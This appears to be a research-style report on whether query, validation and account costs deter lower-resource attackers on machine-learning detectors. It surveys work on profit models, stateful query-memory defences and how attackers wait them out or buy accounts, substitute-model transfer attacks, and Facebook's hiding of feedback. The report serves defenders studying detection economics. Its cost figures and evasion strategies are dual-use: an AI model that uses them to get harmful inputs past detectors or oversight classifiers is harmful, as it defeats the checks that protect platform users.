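# Whether Query and Validation Costs Deter Lower-Resource Attackers on Machine-Learning Detectors

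## When does an attacker choose an easier target?

Security engineers usually assume that a system is only as safe as its weakest point, because the attacker can choose among many attacks and the defender has to block all of them. A detector is a machine-learning classifier that picks out harmful inputs, accounts or actions so that the operator can stop them. By this reasoning, an attacker needs only one working evasion, meaning a harmful input altered so that the detector passes it, and making that evasion harder to find only delays a sufficiently motivated attacker.

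Most people don't have a sufficiently motivated attacker. Cormac Herley's article *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* assumes two billion Internet users and a generous two million attackers. That leaves 1,000 users for each attacker, so hardly anyone can have an attacker who persistently targets them alone. Actual harm is also lower than the weakest-link view would predict. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2013) reports that about 20% of users choose a pet's name or a significant date as a password, and that 90% of people in one survey reused passwords across accounts. Yet estimates of how many users lose control of an account in a given year stay below 5%. The figures date from around 2010 and the survey came from a security vendor, but the gap is so wide that it would remain even if the figures were off by a good deal.

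### Profit over a whole crowd

Florêncio and Herley explain the gap by replacing the duel between one attacker and one victim with two crowds. A mass attacker, who goes after very many targets with the same method, picks an attack and aims it at *N* people. Each person succumbs with some probability, which falls as that person puts more effort into defence, and each yields some gain on succumbing. The service provider, a bank for instance, may still catch the fraud, with probability *S*. The whole campaign costs *C*(*N*). The attacker's expected profit is then:

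(1 − *S*) × (sum over all *N* people of probability of succumbing × gain) − *C*(*N*)

The attack is worth running only if this is above zero. No single careless person decides that. The sum does, and it shrinks as the crowd as a whole takes more care, which is why Florêncio and Herley say that the mass attacker faces a "sum-of-effort" defence. (It isn't quite a plain sum. People who are already too careful to fall for the attack reduce nothing by being more careful still.)

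Their example is a password that is the name of the user's dog. Guessing such passwords can lose money across many users, even though it looks like a security hole when considering a single victim, because knowing the name does sometimes open a bank account. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker targets a million users, that finding each dog's name takes 50 cents' worth of work, that the name is the password for 1 user in 100, and that the bank blocks or reverses 19 thefts in 20. The attacker spends 500,000 dollars, gets into 10,000 accounts and collects from 500 of them. At 500 dollars each, that makes 250,000 dollars, half of what the names cost. The attacker loses money because there was no cheap way to know in advance which 500 users would be profitable.

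The detector enters this formula through *S*, which multiplies everything inside the sum. Florêncio and Herley describe fraud checks at this stage as a "best-shot" defence because the attacker fails if any one check catches the theft. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 95% halves the income from every target, a much larger effect than any one user could have by choosing a better password.

An attacker who wants one particular person still picks the attack with the highest ratio of success probability to cost, which is by definition the victim's weakest link. Cost keeps a mass attacker from doing this to each user in turn. A spammer may reach 350 million people for 100 dollars, but researching a single person costs vastly more than the spammer spends per recipient.

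### Scalable and targeted attacks

Herley calls an attack scalable if its cost grows more slowly than the number of people attacked, so that doubling that number adds very little to the cost. Examples include bulk phishing emails, worms, and web pages that infect their visitors. All other attacks are non-scalable, or targeted. Their cost rises in proportion to the number of targets because each one takes work, such as guessing a password from personal knowledge or writing an email for one recipient. Some frauds begin as scalable attacks and become non-scalable. The "Nigerian prince" scam starts with bulk email, at almost no cost per recipient, and then takes days of individual correspondence with whoever answers.

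Scalable attacks are conspicuous, so they attract defenders and rival criminals. Targeted attacks reach far fewer people, so they must gain more from each victim. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, argues that this is possible only where value is visible and concentrated among a few people. He puts the share of people in the United States with above-average wealth at under 2%. That number looks low, but the argument only requires that this group be a small minority. Attacking anyone outside it would lower the targeted attacker's average return, so the attacker leaves those people alone.

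A defender can stop an attack from scaling by imposing expense or work that recurs with every target. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* gives the examples of a small charge on each email and randomised memory layout, which forces an attacker to redo work on each machine. Expense or work that the attacker faces only once does not have this effect.

### Why thin pickings hurt more than proportionally

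A target is viable if attacking it is profitable. Suppose a share *d* of targets is viable, and an attacker gains *G* net from each viable target and loses *C* on each of the others. Attacking everybody is profitable when *dG* > (1 − *d*)*C*, which *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) rearranges to *d* > *C*/(*G* + *C*). If 1 target in 100 is viable, the net gain from a success has to be more than 99 times the cost of a failure.

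When the density of viable targets falls below that threshold, the attacker has to select targets by visible traits, such as an address, an occupation or a reply to an email. In an invented example, an attacker faces a population of 10,000, gains 9 from each success and loses 1 from each failure. One visible trait appears in 80% of viable targets and 10% of the others, and the attacker pursues everyone who has it.

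| | 1 in 10 viable | 1 in 100 viable |
|---|---|---|
| Viable targets with the sign | 800 | 80 |
| Other targets with the sign | 900 | 990 |
| Gain from successes | 7,200 | 720 |
| Cost of failures | 900 | 990 |
| Profit | 6,300 | −270 |

A tenfold drop in density turned an attack with 800 victims into one that nobody would run. The sign is as informative as before and each victim is worth as much, but the people who merely look promising are no rarer, and the attacker has to pay for all of them.

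When the signs are finer, the attacker cuts back rather than stopping altogether. Herley gives each target a score that ranks a random viable target above a random non-viable one 90% of the time, and keeps the gain at nine times the cost. When the density of viable targets drops from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, the best strategy goes from attacking 81.8% of viable targets to attacking 34%. The number of victims falls almost 24-fold and the number of people attacked about 15-fold. The same figures imply that profit falls about 32-fold. A different assumed spread of scores would change the size of these drops but not their direction.

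Herley's attacker works down the ranked list until the share of viable targets reached is growing only (1 − *d*)/*d* × *C*/*G* times as fast as the share of non-viable ones. When the density *d* is small, doubling the cost *C* moves that stopping point about as far as halving *d*. So if each new target requires fresh queries (inputs sent to the detector to see how it responds) or fresh validation (tests to confirm that an evasion works reliably), the defender benefits more than proportionally, just as with a shortage of viable targets.

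Variety among targets helps in the same way. When Herley splits one pool of viable targets into 20 smaller pools, each needing its own attack, the share of viable targets that the attacker goes after drops from 34% to just under 2%. Sites running different detectors would get some of this benefit if an evasion built for one detector failed against the others.

Attackers with little money also risk going broke before their first success, which average returns don't show. If a success pays 1,000 times the cost of an attempt, the most profitable strategy finds one victim per thousand or so attempts, and Herley calculates a 36.8% chance of no victim at all in the first 1,000. At 20 dollars an attempt, an attacker who starts with 10,000 dollars has about a 60% chance of going broke before the first success. Such an attacker must stick to near-certain prospects. If 1 target in 10,000 is viable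 and the attacker can afford only 20 attempts per success, they need signs that are 500 times as common among viable targets as among the rest. Learning such signs takes examples of past victims, which a beginner doesn't have. Herley assumes here that criminals do not pool their results, and a trade in lists of past victims would weaken this part of the argument.

### The least protected, and the defender who waits

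The attackers discussed so far choose targets by how much they are likely to yield. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) studies an attacker who chooses the least protected target. In its "weakest target" game, each of *N* players picks a level of protection between 0 and 1, and the attacker compromises only the player with the lowest level. The game represents spammers who need a machine, no matter whose, and attackers of limited skill who use automated toolkits. Both are much like lower-resource attackers in general, meaning attackers with little money, skill or time.

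The game has no stable set of fixed choices. If everyone chooses the same level of protection, any player can avoid the whole expected loss by spending slightly more, and the next player then has the same reason to move. Players therefore randomise. As the group grows, they rely less on insurance, such as backups, and more on the chance that their level of protection won't be the lowest. All this spending determines who is attacked but doesn't prevent the attack.

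The outcome changes if the attack on the weakest player succeeds only with a probability that falls as that player's protection rises, reaching zero at full protection. If a unit of protection also costs no more than a unit of insurance, the only pure-strategy equilibrium is one in which everyone protects fully and the attacker compromises no machines. Competing to avoid being the least protected becomes useful because even the weakest player can have enough protection to stop an attack.

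In the sum-of-effort case, which Grossklags and colleagues call "total effort", each of the *N* players who invests in protection receives only 1/*N* of the benefit, so in a large group almost nobody invests. One defender's protection helps the others under a mass attack, but makes them more likely targets under a weakest-target attack.

Attackers also move between methods against the same defender. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) models a defender who faces several possible attacks and knows only roughly what each would cost an attacker. The attacker knows the exact costs and uses the cheapest attack still open, if it is profitable. The defender then blocks that attack, and the next round begins. The paper's example is British payment-card fraud, which moved to other channels once banks required PINs.

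Their worked case has 25 possible attacks. The cheapest is expected to cost the attacker 15,000 dollars, and each one after it costs 1,000 dollars more. A successful attack costs the defender 25,000 dollars. With no uncertainty, the best defender blocks 11 threats and suffers no attacks. If the attacker gains what the defender loses, this is because the cheapest remaining attack costs 26,000 dollars, more than the attacker would gain. Each earlier defence only moves the attacker to a method that costs 1,000 dollars more, so anyone judging the programme after the fifth would have seen attacks continue and called it a failure.

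In Böhme and Moore's model, a defender facing uncertainty can do better by delaying some investments until attacks occur. When uncertainty is moderate, a defender who can invest only once blocks 12 threats, is attacked in 2.4% of rounds and gets a 31.2% return on security spending. A defender who can react blocks 9 threats in advance and is attacked in 6.1% of rounds, but gets a 52.8% return. When uncertainty is higher, the defender who can invest only once blocks nothing and is attacked in every round, while the one who can react blocks 7 threats in advance and is attacked in 15.7% of rounds. These returns count only the defender's own losses, not those of customers harmed in the meantime. The model's attacker also knows more than most attackers on a detector, who have to query it to find out which evasions are easy.

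### When extra cost moves an attack and when it removes one

Displacement means that the attacker switches to another target, method, time or tool, whereas deterrence means that the attacker gives up.

Suppose an attacker would net 60 from attacking site A and 50 from site B, the best alternative. Switching to B would cost 5 in new tools and testing, leaving a net return of 45. A's defender then raises the cost of attacking A by *x*.

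- While *x* is below 15, the attacker stays at A and pays, perhaps adapting the attack to get past the defence more cheaply.
- Once *x* passes 15, the attacker leaves for B. There are as many attacks as before, and the attacker is 15 worse off.
- No value of *x*, however large, makes the attacker quit, because B still pays 45.

If switching cost 50 or more, this attacker would gain nothing by moving to B and would stay at A until *x* reached 60, then stop. Deterrence therefore requires that no substitute return more than it costs to switch to it. A's defender can be satisfied long before that condition is met, because A only has to be a less attractive target than B.

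The result changes if both sites add the cost at the same time, for example because they buy the same detector. If each adds 50, A is still worth 10 to the attacker and B is worth nothing, so the attacker stays at A. The attack ends when the cost reaches 60 at both sites, whereas a cost of 15 at A alone is enough to move the attacker to B.

The number of substitute targets matters because attackers compete for the same proceeds. Florêncio and Herley allow for several attackers hitting the same victim and sharing what they take. If 10 identical sites each yield 100 a week in total, and 20 attackers each spend 20 a week, each attacker takes in 50. If one site closes, the same 20 attackers share 900, or 45 each, and nobody leaves. If six close, each takes in 20, which just covers their costs. Five attackers quit when a seventh closes, because the three remaining sites can support only 15. If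 50 attackers had been working the ten sites from the start, they would already have been at break-even, and the first closure would have driven out five. A defence that seems only to displace attackers in a young and profitable line of crime may therefore deter some of them in a saturated one.

None of this applies to an attacker who sends a campaign to everyone instead of choosing targets. The campaign fails against protected defenders, but one defender's extra protection does not divert attacks to others. It only slightly reduces the campaign's total return. When enough defenders add protection, that return falls below the campaign's cost and the attack ends for everyone.

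### Where the argument is weak

Very valuable targets have no close substitute. If A is worth 10,000 to an attacker and B is worth 50, A's defender has to raise the cost of attacking A by almost the whole difference before the attacker switches to B. Up to that point the weakest-link view holds, and defence depends on making success improbable. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculates how much layers of defence can reduce the chance of a breach. If each of ten layers fails 43% of the time, independently of the others, five attempts carry a one-in-a-thousand chance of a breach. By the same formula, twenty such layers would keep the chance at one in a thousand over about 21,000 attempts.

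That result holds only if every attempt starts from scratch. If attackers learn, and each layer stays broken once they have beaten it, the number of attempts they need grows only in proportion to the number of layers. The defence then depends on the chance of detecting each attempt. Lohn's example has 15 layers, each taking about 20 attempts to break, and every attempt carries a 5% risk of exposure. Even with 100,000 attackers, the chance that any of them gets through undetected is below 5%. However, Lohn treats the layers as separate obstacles, and two detectors trained on similar data may well share a blind spot and so count as one layer.

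The profit calculation doesn't apply to attackers who don't want money. Florêncio and Herley explicitly exclude attackers motivated by revenge, curiosity or fame, as well as persistent attackers set on one victim. An angry former partner, for example, has no substitute target. Such an attacker also avoids the hardest part of the criminal's job, turning a stolen password into cash, which takes accomplices and irreversible transfers. Someone who only wanted to read the messages is finished on getting in. These people can still be stopped if an attack takes more time, skill or patience than they have, but the formulas above are little help in estimating those limits.

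Once an evasion works and can be reused, the cost of developing it no longer deters attackers, whether they paid it themselves or a toolmaker did. Attacking another target then costs almost nothing, so *C*/(*G* + *C*) falls towards zero and attacking everyone is profitable even if viable targets are very rare. A requirement of ten thousand queries may therefore seriously hinder the person who develops an evasion without hindering the people who buy it. Defenders can make the cost recur by changing the detector often enough that old evasions stop working or by forcing attackers to do new work for each target.

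Language models make it cheaper to give each victim individual attention. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that attackers will be able to tailor attacks to each user, for example by reading the files on an infected machine and setting the ransom accordingly. In Herley's terms, this lowers *C* and makes previously hidden value visible, which reduces two of the targeted attacker's handicaps. Models also make smaller groups of victims worth attacking, because they can look for easy bugs in products with a few thousand users, which were seldom worth a skilled person's time. In May 2025, some of the attacks in the paper were still too expensive to run widely, but they become cheaper as model prices fall.

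Attackers can choose an easier target only if they can tell how well each target is protected. *Understanding and influencing attackers' decisions* (Cremonini and Nizovtsev, 2006) compares attackers who have this information with attackers who don't, and finds that a given security measure has a stronger effect when attackers can tell targets apart and switch. Well-protected systems therefore have more reason to reveal their protection than poorly protected ones. *Risks and Benefits of Signaling Information System Characteristics to Strategic Attackers* (Cremonini and Nizovtsev, 2009) treats such signals as a deterrent, though in this report's terms much of the effect is displacement, since the attackers turn to less-protected targets.

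Most detectors are hidden defences. Operators rarely publish how a detector works or how strict it is, because attackers would use the information. An attacker therefore has to spend money on queries to learn how strong a detector is. Someone who has spent 40 on probing site A and needs only 10 more to finish will ignore the 40 and compare the remaining 10 with the cost of starting again at site B. As a result, an attacker may stay at a site they would have skipped if its detector's strength had been visible. Hidden strength still lowers the average return from attacking sites of that kind, but the site that paid for the detector shares this benefit with all the others.

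## How much does it cost an attacker to query a detector many times?

Queries are cheap if an attacker pays only for the answers. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, report that Google's image-recognition service costs $1.50 per thousand queries. The first method for finding evasions from a classifier's decisions alone needed more than 100,000 queries, which would cost more than $150 at that rate. Later methods needed 10 to 1,000 times fewer queries, which would reduce the cost to between about $0.15 and $15.

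Sums this small would deter almost nobody, but they are only a small part of the burden of attacking a real detector. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) criticises research on evasion for assuming that attackers can query a system freely and unobserved. A real operator can see the queries, which look very different from ordinary use, and can then slow down, suspend or close the account.

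### Flagged queries and harmless-looking ones

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, put this into a formula with two prices:

cost = (total queries × base cost) + (flagged queries × cost of a flag)

The base cost is the fees, bandwidth and time that any query takes. The cost of a flag is what the attacker loses when the detector classifies a query as harmful, such as a share of the value of an account that the operator will soon suspend. Flagged queries include those the detector wrongly classifies as harmful, such as a photo of a puppy, but not harmful queries that evade it.

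Existing methods did badly by this measure. Debenedetti and colleagues tested five, one in two versions, and found that the detector flagged between 50% and 84% of their queries. The method that used the fewest queries made 328 for a typical picture, of which 244 were flagged. The one that used the most made 9,731, of which 4,975 were flagged. The tests used everyday photographs, with the picture's true category standing in for "harmful". All the methods had been designed to keep the total number of queries low, regardless of how many were flagged.

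The same researchers then attacked a commercial detector of sexual images with 200 test pictures. An existing method needed 225 queries for a typical picture, and the detector flagged 172 of them. A version redesigned to avoid flags needed 311 queries, of which 79 were flagged. The redesigned version used 38% more queries but drew 54% fewer flags, so which method looks more efficient depends on whether one counts queries or flags.

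Debenedetti and colleagues converted the number of flags into a number of accounts using a rule Meta had published for its social networks, which restricts posting after seven violations. At seven flags per account, the existing search uses up about 25 accounts and the redesigned one about 12.

Both account figures are rough because they combine query counts measured on the commercial service with Meta's penalty rules. The commercial service sells verdicts on this kind of picture and doesn't punish anyone for sending one. Meta's seventh violation also brings only a one-day restriction, and the 30-day restriction comes at the tenth. An attacker willing to lose a day could therefore get by with about 18 accounts for 172 queries, or 8 for 79. However, those query counts produced an evasion of the required quality for only half of the test pictures, and the other half needed more queries.

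### What the accounts cost and when the search pays

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) models an attacker's payoff as the reward minus the cost if detected. In a search, the attacker pays that cost again with every flag. The search is worth running if

expected earnings from the evasion > (total queries × base cost) + (flagged queries × cost of a flag)

If an account lasts for seven flags, each flag costs the attacker a seventh of the account's price. The query fees hardly matter, since 311 queries at Google's 2019 price come to 47 cents. The table shows the cost of the accounts at four hypothetical account prices. Real prices depend on how strictly a site checks new sign-ups.

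| Price of one account (dollars) | Existing search, 25 accounts | Redesigned search, 12 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.50 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 25 | 12 |
| 10 | 250 | 120 |
| 50 | 1,250 | 600 |

Suppose the attacker expects to earn 20 dollars from getting the picture through. Leaving the base cost aside, the existing search breaks even when accounts cost 80 cents each, and the 2023 paper's redesigned search breaks even when they cost 1.67 dollars. A price of one dollar per account would therefore deter an attacker who uses the existing search but not one who uses the redesigned search. A price of 10 dollars would deter both.

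The 20 dollars have to include everything the evasion will earn before the operator notices and blocks it. Each of these searches gets one picture past the detector, so the attacker pays once per picture, however many people see it. For a spammer who can show one picture to a million people, even 600 dollars may be a small expense. Someone with a thousand different pictures to post has to pay for a thousand searches, which means about 12,000 accounts for the redesigned search.

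### When harmless-looking queries add up

The redesigned searches reduce flags by sending more queries that the detector passes. This was a good trade against the commercial detector, where 179 more unflagged queries led to 93 fewer flags. Other trades were much worse. One redesigned method, tested on everyday photographs, avoided about 340 flags per picture but required some 1.1 million more unflagged queries, or roughly 3,300 for each flag avoided.

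Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that avoiding flagged queries by sending many harmless-looking ones also uses up accounts. Their example is the social network X, which allows 2,400 posts a day and, they assume, suspends an account after about ten violations. In a search with 100 flagged queries and a million harmless-looking ones, the flagged queries would get 10 accounts suspended. The harmless-looking queries would take about 400 accounts if the attacker opened a new one each time the daily limit was reached. Each of those accounts could also send ten flagged queries, so the flagged queries the attacker tried to avoid would require no extra accounts.

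Under these limits, a flag costs as much as 240 harmless-looking queries. Debenedetti and colleagues had guessed at a ratio of between 1,000 and 10,000, also from the published rules of Facebook and X. Much of the gap arises because they allowed the attack a few days, and each extra day lets every surviving account send another 2,400 posts. The attacker in the example would need six weeks to send the million queries with ten accounts, and over a year with one. Attackers facing a daily limit can therefore use more accounts or take more time, depending on which they have more of.

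At a ratio of 240, using 3,300 harmless-looking queries to avoid one flag is not worthwhile. The original version of that search would lose about 95 accounts to flags, while the redesigned one would need more than 470 accounts to finish its queries in a day. Debenedetti and colleagues judged their most extreme versions impractical for most purposes. The correction barely changes the commercial example, because 232 harmless-looking queries are a tenth of one account's daily allowance.

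Salmani and colleagues also built searches that keep the total cost as low as they can for a given ratio, improving on earlier methods by up to 40% in some settings. Neither a penalty for flags nor a limit on volume will therefore do much alone. Attackers can respond to harsh penalties without a volume limit by sending almost entirely harmless-looking queries, and to a tight limit with mild penalties by sending fewer queries and accepting more flags.

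### Detectors that remember past queries

An attacker searching for an evasion sends many nearly identical inputs. Most detectors assess each input separately, so they miss this pattern. Chen and colleagues proposed a detector that stores each user's recent queries and compares every new one with them. If a new query is too close to 50 earlier ones, the system treats it as part of a search and cancels the account. They call this a detection. Unlike a flag, it means the system has identified the search, even if each picture in it looked harmless.

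They measured the defence by the number of detections before an evasion succeeds, since each one costs the attacker an account. Two standard methods triggered 288 and 6,377 detections. After the researchers had tried to beat their own system with searches disguised in various ways, the best one still triggered 97, over about 13,400 queries. (Another triggered 82 but seldom succeeded.)

They then asked what an evasion would cost an attacker who has only one account and must not lose it. The thought experiment favors the attacker by assuming advance knowledge of which query would trigger a detection, so the attacker can stop just before it. What happens next depends on how the memory works.

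- If the system stores each query for 100 hours, the attacker waits for the memory to clear. Doing that 97 times takes 9,700 hours, or about 13 months, for one evasion.
- If the system stores the last 10,000 queries, the attacker sends 10,000 random pictures to push the old ones out. Doing that 97 times takes 970,000 queries, which cost about 1,500 dollars at Google's price.

Without the defence, the 13,400 queries would cost about 20 dollars and the attacker wouldn't have to wait. Storage for the defence costs the provider little. Even a user who queried at Google's maximum rate for 100 hours would fill only 5.5 gigabytes, which cost 14 cents a month to store. That figure excludes the computing time needed to search the memory.

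An attacker with more accounts can avoid the year of waiting. With 97 disposable accounts, the attacker can accept every detection and never wait. At a dollar per account, the evasion costs $97 in accounts plus $20 in queries. In the version with a fixed-size memory, clearing the memory costs $15 each time, so using a new account is cheaper if it costs less than $15. An attacker who could foresee detections would do better still, because no accounts would be lost. The attacker would use each account for part of the search and then leave it idle for 100 hours, so the same 97 accounts would produce a new evasion about every four days.

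So a per-account memory deters attackers only to the extent that accounts are hard to get. For someone with one verified account and no way to get another, 13 months is probably prohibitive. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, consider this the wrong attacker to plan for, because measurement studies show that online attackers commonly run many accounts and can pass partial results from one to the next. When they tested the 2019 system against attackers who carried on after each detection, between 78% and 100% of attacks succeeded. The system caught fewer than 2% of the attack queries because it cleared its memory after every detection to save computing time.

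Their own system, Blacklight, compares each query with earlier ones from all accounts and rejects any that match. It needs about two gigabytes for a million queries. In their tests, it usually detected an attack within two to six queries, and no attack succeeded within 100,000. An attacker can still wait for the system to clear its memory, which they assume happens once a day. The fastest attack would then take 1,092 days, or about three years. Buying accounts doesn't shorten this wait, because the system checks queries from every account against the same memory. But the attacker could work on many pictures during those three years, so the wait delays the first evasion more than it limits the total number of evasions.

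*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) reports that attackers have since evaded several memory-based defences, including Blacklight, by designing their searches around them, and that researchers have developed new versions that catch those searches. Most of this work concerns images. In malware detection, *MalProtect* (2023) reports that searches evaded detectors without a memory over 70% of the time on average, and evaded earlier memory-based defences over 60% of the time in most cases. With the paper's own defence, the rate was about 18% at worst.

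### How low the number of queries can go

All of these defences make each query, or each near-repeat, more expensive, so they deter little if the attacker needs very few queries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports evading commercial image-labelling services, including Google's, Tencent's and Baidu's, with 10 to 20 queries, where the best earlier method took tens or hundreds. A detector may be harder to fool than a labelling service. But if 20 queries were also enough against a detector that flags half of them, the attacker would receive ten flags and use up two accounts. The attacker who expected to earn 20 dollars would then break even with accounts at 10 dollars each, up from 1.67.

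A search that short would also end before the 2019 system could detect it, because that system needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. Blacklight can detect an attack sooner. Li and colleagues simulated more efficient searches by keeping only ten queries from each existing one, and Blacklight still detected nearly all attacks by three of the five methods. For the other two, the detection rates were 48% and 31%.

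In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) study detectors for which either the inputs that pass or the inputs that get flagged form a convex region, where a straight line between any two points stays inside the region. Many simple spam filters and anomaly detectors are of this kind. The attacker wants an evasion close to the smallest change that would work, with size measured as the sum of the changes to all the detector's features. The paper proves that the number of queries needed grows only polynomially with the number of features, so a defender can't make the search exponentially long by adding features.

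A polynomial number of queries can cost very different amounts. Suppose a detector has 1,000 features and an attacker wants to come within 1% of the smallest change that evades it. If the flagged inputs form a convex region, the bounds in the proof come to about 16,000 queries, or 24 dollars at Google's price. If only the inputs that pass form a convex region, the bound grows with the fifth power of the number of features and comes to on the order of 10^15 queries, which would cost over a trillion dollars. Both are upper limits, and an attacker may need far fewer queries, but the second is too high to be much help in planning an attack.

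The result also depends on how the attacker measures the size of a change. For straight-line distance and a convex flagged region, Nelson and colleagues prove that the worst-case number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. With 100 features, an attacker who insists on coming within 10% of the smallest change may need more than 10^37 queries. One who accepts a change twice as large as necessary needs at least about 1.3 million in the worst case, or 2,000 dollars. Attackers with few resources have little reason to insist on a change close to the smallest.

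These counts give every query the same weight, and Nelson and colleagues deliberately ignore the attacker's need to stay unnoticed. They also list practical obstacles that would make an attack harder. A spammer may not know which features the filter measures, may get only partial feedback from it, and has to send real emails, which are much harder to construct than points in a mathematical space.

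Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, prove minimums for the number of queries an attacker needs. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows how the classifier was trained, but not on which examples. To succeed, the attacker must find evasions for at least half as many inputs as someone who knew the classifier perfectly. The number of queries needed grows in proportion to the number of training examples for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example, and in proportion to the number of features for one simple type of neural network. They prove both results on artificial tasks and suspect that linear classifiers and ordinary neural networks are much easier to attack than the nearest-example kind.

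Unlike the searches described above, Głuch and Urbanke's attack uses its queries to produce a method for altering any new input without further queries.

### Evasions that need no queries

An attacker can also train a substitute model for the same task, develop evasions against it and send only the finished evasions to the real detector. The development takes no queries to the target, so the defender has nothing to flag, limit or remember until the first real attempt. Chen and colleagues say that their defense, which remembers past queries, can't detect such attacks.

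Many of these evasions, however, fail on the real target. Chen and colleagues tested two ways of making them, and 59% and 74% of the altered pictures fooled an ordinary classifier. Training the classifier on examples of such evasions cut those rates to 16% and 14%. It also raised the error rate on unaltered pictures from 7.8% to 14.6%, so the classifier then got altered pictures wrong about as often as unaltered ones. The attacker in this test had the classifier's own training data. Lee and colleagues point out that a substitute needs data closely resembling the target's and that building one for a complex target takes a lot of computing, so a beginner would probably do worse.

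However, a low success rate is less of an obstacle when the attacker has many different pictures and any of them will do. If 15% of finished evasions get through and each failure results in one flag, the attacker collects fewer than six flags per success on average. At seven flags per account, that is less than one account per success, compared with 12 accounts for the redesigned search on the commercial detector. An attacker who must get one particular picture through has an 85% chance of failing with it, and then needs a different substitute or a search on the real detector.

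An attacker with enough interchangeable pictures may not need an evasion. Chen and colleagues note that their classifier was right 92% of the time, so an attacker who would accept any mistake would find one after about 13 ordinary pictures. A detector that missed 8% of harmful pictures would let one through about as often, and the attacker would draw about 12 flags and lose two accounts for each picture that passed. Searches that take hundreds of queries matter to attackers who need a particular input to pass. For a mass attacker with plenty of material, the detector's ordinary miss rate may instead determine how many attempts are needed.

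## What changes when the attacker cannot tell whether an attempt worked?

The searches in the previous section all depend on feedback. The attacker sends a query, sees whether it passed and uses the answer to choose the next one. An operator can therefore make a search harder without improving the detector, by delaying the answer, hiding it or making it unreliable. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), which draws on experience with Gmail, advises operators to give attackers as little feedback as possible, as late as possible. For example, a refusal shouldn't come with a detailed error code or a confidence score.

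### Facebook's cycle of attack and response

Engineers at Facebook set out the reasoning in 2011, when their system was checking 25 billion user actions a day. Stein, Chen and Mangla, in *Facebook Immune System*, describe the contest as a cycle of four phases:

1. Attack: the attack is running and the operator hasn't noticed it.
2. Detect: the operator has noticed it and is preparing a response, for instance by training a model.
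3. Defense: the response has made the attack ineffective, but the attacker hasn't noticed.
4. Mutate: the attacker has noticed and is changing the attack to get around the response.

The attacker makes money during the Attack and Detect phases, then little or none until the cycle starts again. The operator therefore tries to shorten those two phases and lengthen the other two, Defense and Mutate.

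Suppose an attack earns 100 dollars a day while it works, and each new version costs 300 dollars to build. If the operator takes five days to stop each version, the attacker earns 500 dollars and keeps 200. Longer Defense and Mutate phases don't change that profit, but they delay the next one. An attacker who also pays 15 dollars a day for servers and accounts makes 50 dollars per version if the cycle takes ten days, and loses 100 dollars if it takes twenty. An attacker with no running costs still profits from every version, and gives up only if something else pays better per day.

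To lengthen the Defense phase, Facebook hid its responses from attackers. Suspected phishers could still see the messages they had sent, but nobody else could, including the intended victims. Facebook also interfered with "attack canaries", the checks attackers use to see whether an attack still works. To lengthen the Mutate phase, it relied on features that are hard to change. Phishers had beaten the text filters by adding punctuation, HTML tags and images to their messages, which took almost no effort. Once the system also looked at IP addresses, phishers needed networks of hijacked computers and proxies to continue.

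Easier software development shortens Mutate again. Riot Games, which makes League of Legends and Valorant, sees this in cheating software. Koskinas, in *How You Can Win Games and Reclaim Taskbar Space*, reports that anyone with a subscription to an AI coding agent can now produce a cheat, and that many cheats have only one user. Recognising each cheat separately would be hopeless, so Riot looks for the methods cheats use to get into the core of the operating system, which are harder to change than the cheats themselves.

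An operator can sometimes hide a response from the attacker without delaying it. When Facebook hides a phishing message, the victim never receives it, so the protection is immediate even though the attacker learns of it late. Stein and colleagues want protection to be fast because attacks on a social network can grow exponentially. They would rather accept a 2% rate of false positives (legitimate users or actions that the detector wrongly treats as harmful) today, when an attack has reached 1,000 users, than a 1% rate tomorrow, when it has reached 100,000. But when an action is public, hiding the response requires a delay. Anybody can check whether an Instagram follow is still there, so an operator who doesn't want the attacker to notice the response has to leave the follow up for a while.

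### What waiting costs

Suppose finding an evasion takes thirty rounds of trial and error, each depending on the result of the one before. The search takes half an hour if each result arrives after a minute, and thirty days if each arrives after a day. The attacker sends the same queries and triggers the same flags in both cases, so the longer delay adds only time.

An attacker who spends thirty days waiting for results does much less than thirty days of work, since they can do other things while they wait. But they earn nothing from the evasion until the search is finished, and the operator may change the detector before then. If the operator retrains it every two weeks, a thirty-day search succeeds only if most of what the attacker has learned still holds after retraining.

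Tests that don't depend on one another can run at the same time. Suppose a site blocks any account that exceeds a daily limit on actions, and the attacker knows only that the limit is between 1 and 1,000. With one account, the attacker can halve the range each day and find the limit in ten days. With nine accounts set to different levels, the attacker can shrink the range tenfold each day and find it in three. With 999 accounts, the search takes one day. Waiting a day for each result therefore slows the attacker most when they have few accounts or when the tests have to follow one another.

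### The Instagram experiment

*Following Their Footsteps* (DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues, 2018) compared immediate and delayed responses in a controlled experiment on real abusers. The researchers were from the University of California, San Diego, and Facebook, which owns Instagram.

The researchers studied businesses that sell popularity on Instagram. Customers hand over their passwords, and the service uses their accounts to like and follow other people. Boostgram, Instalex and Instazood made customers' accounts follow strangers in the hope that some would follow back. In the researchers' tests, 10% to 16% did. Hublaagram made its customers' accounts like and follow one another. Instalex and Instazood were franchises of the same company, and the researchers counted them as one service because they couldn't tell the two apart. They dropped a fifth service, which Instagram's existing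 defences had already contained.

The researchers estimated that the services together took in more than a million dollars a month. Many of their customers were much closer to lower-resource attackers, since they needed no skill and could buy a day of automation from Instazood for 34 cents.

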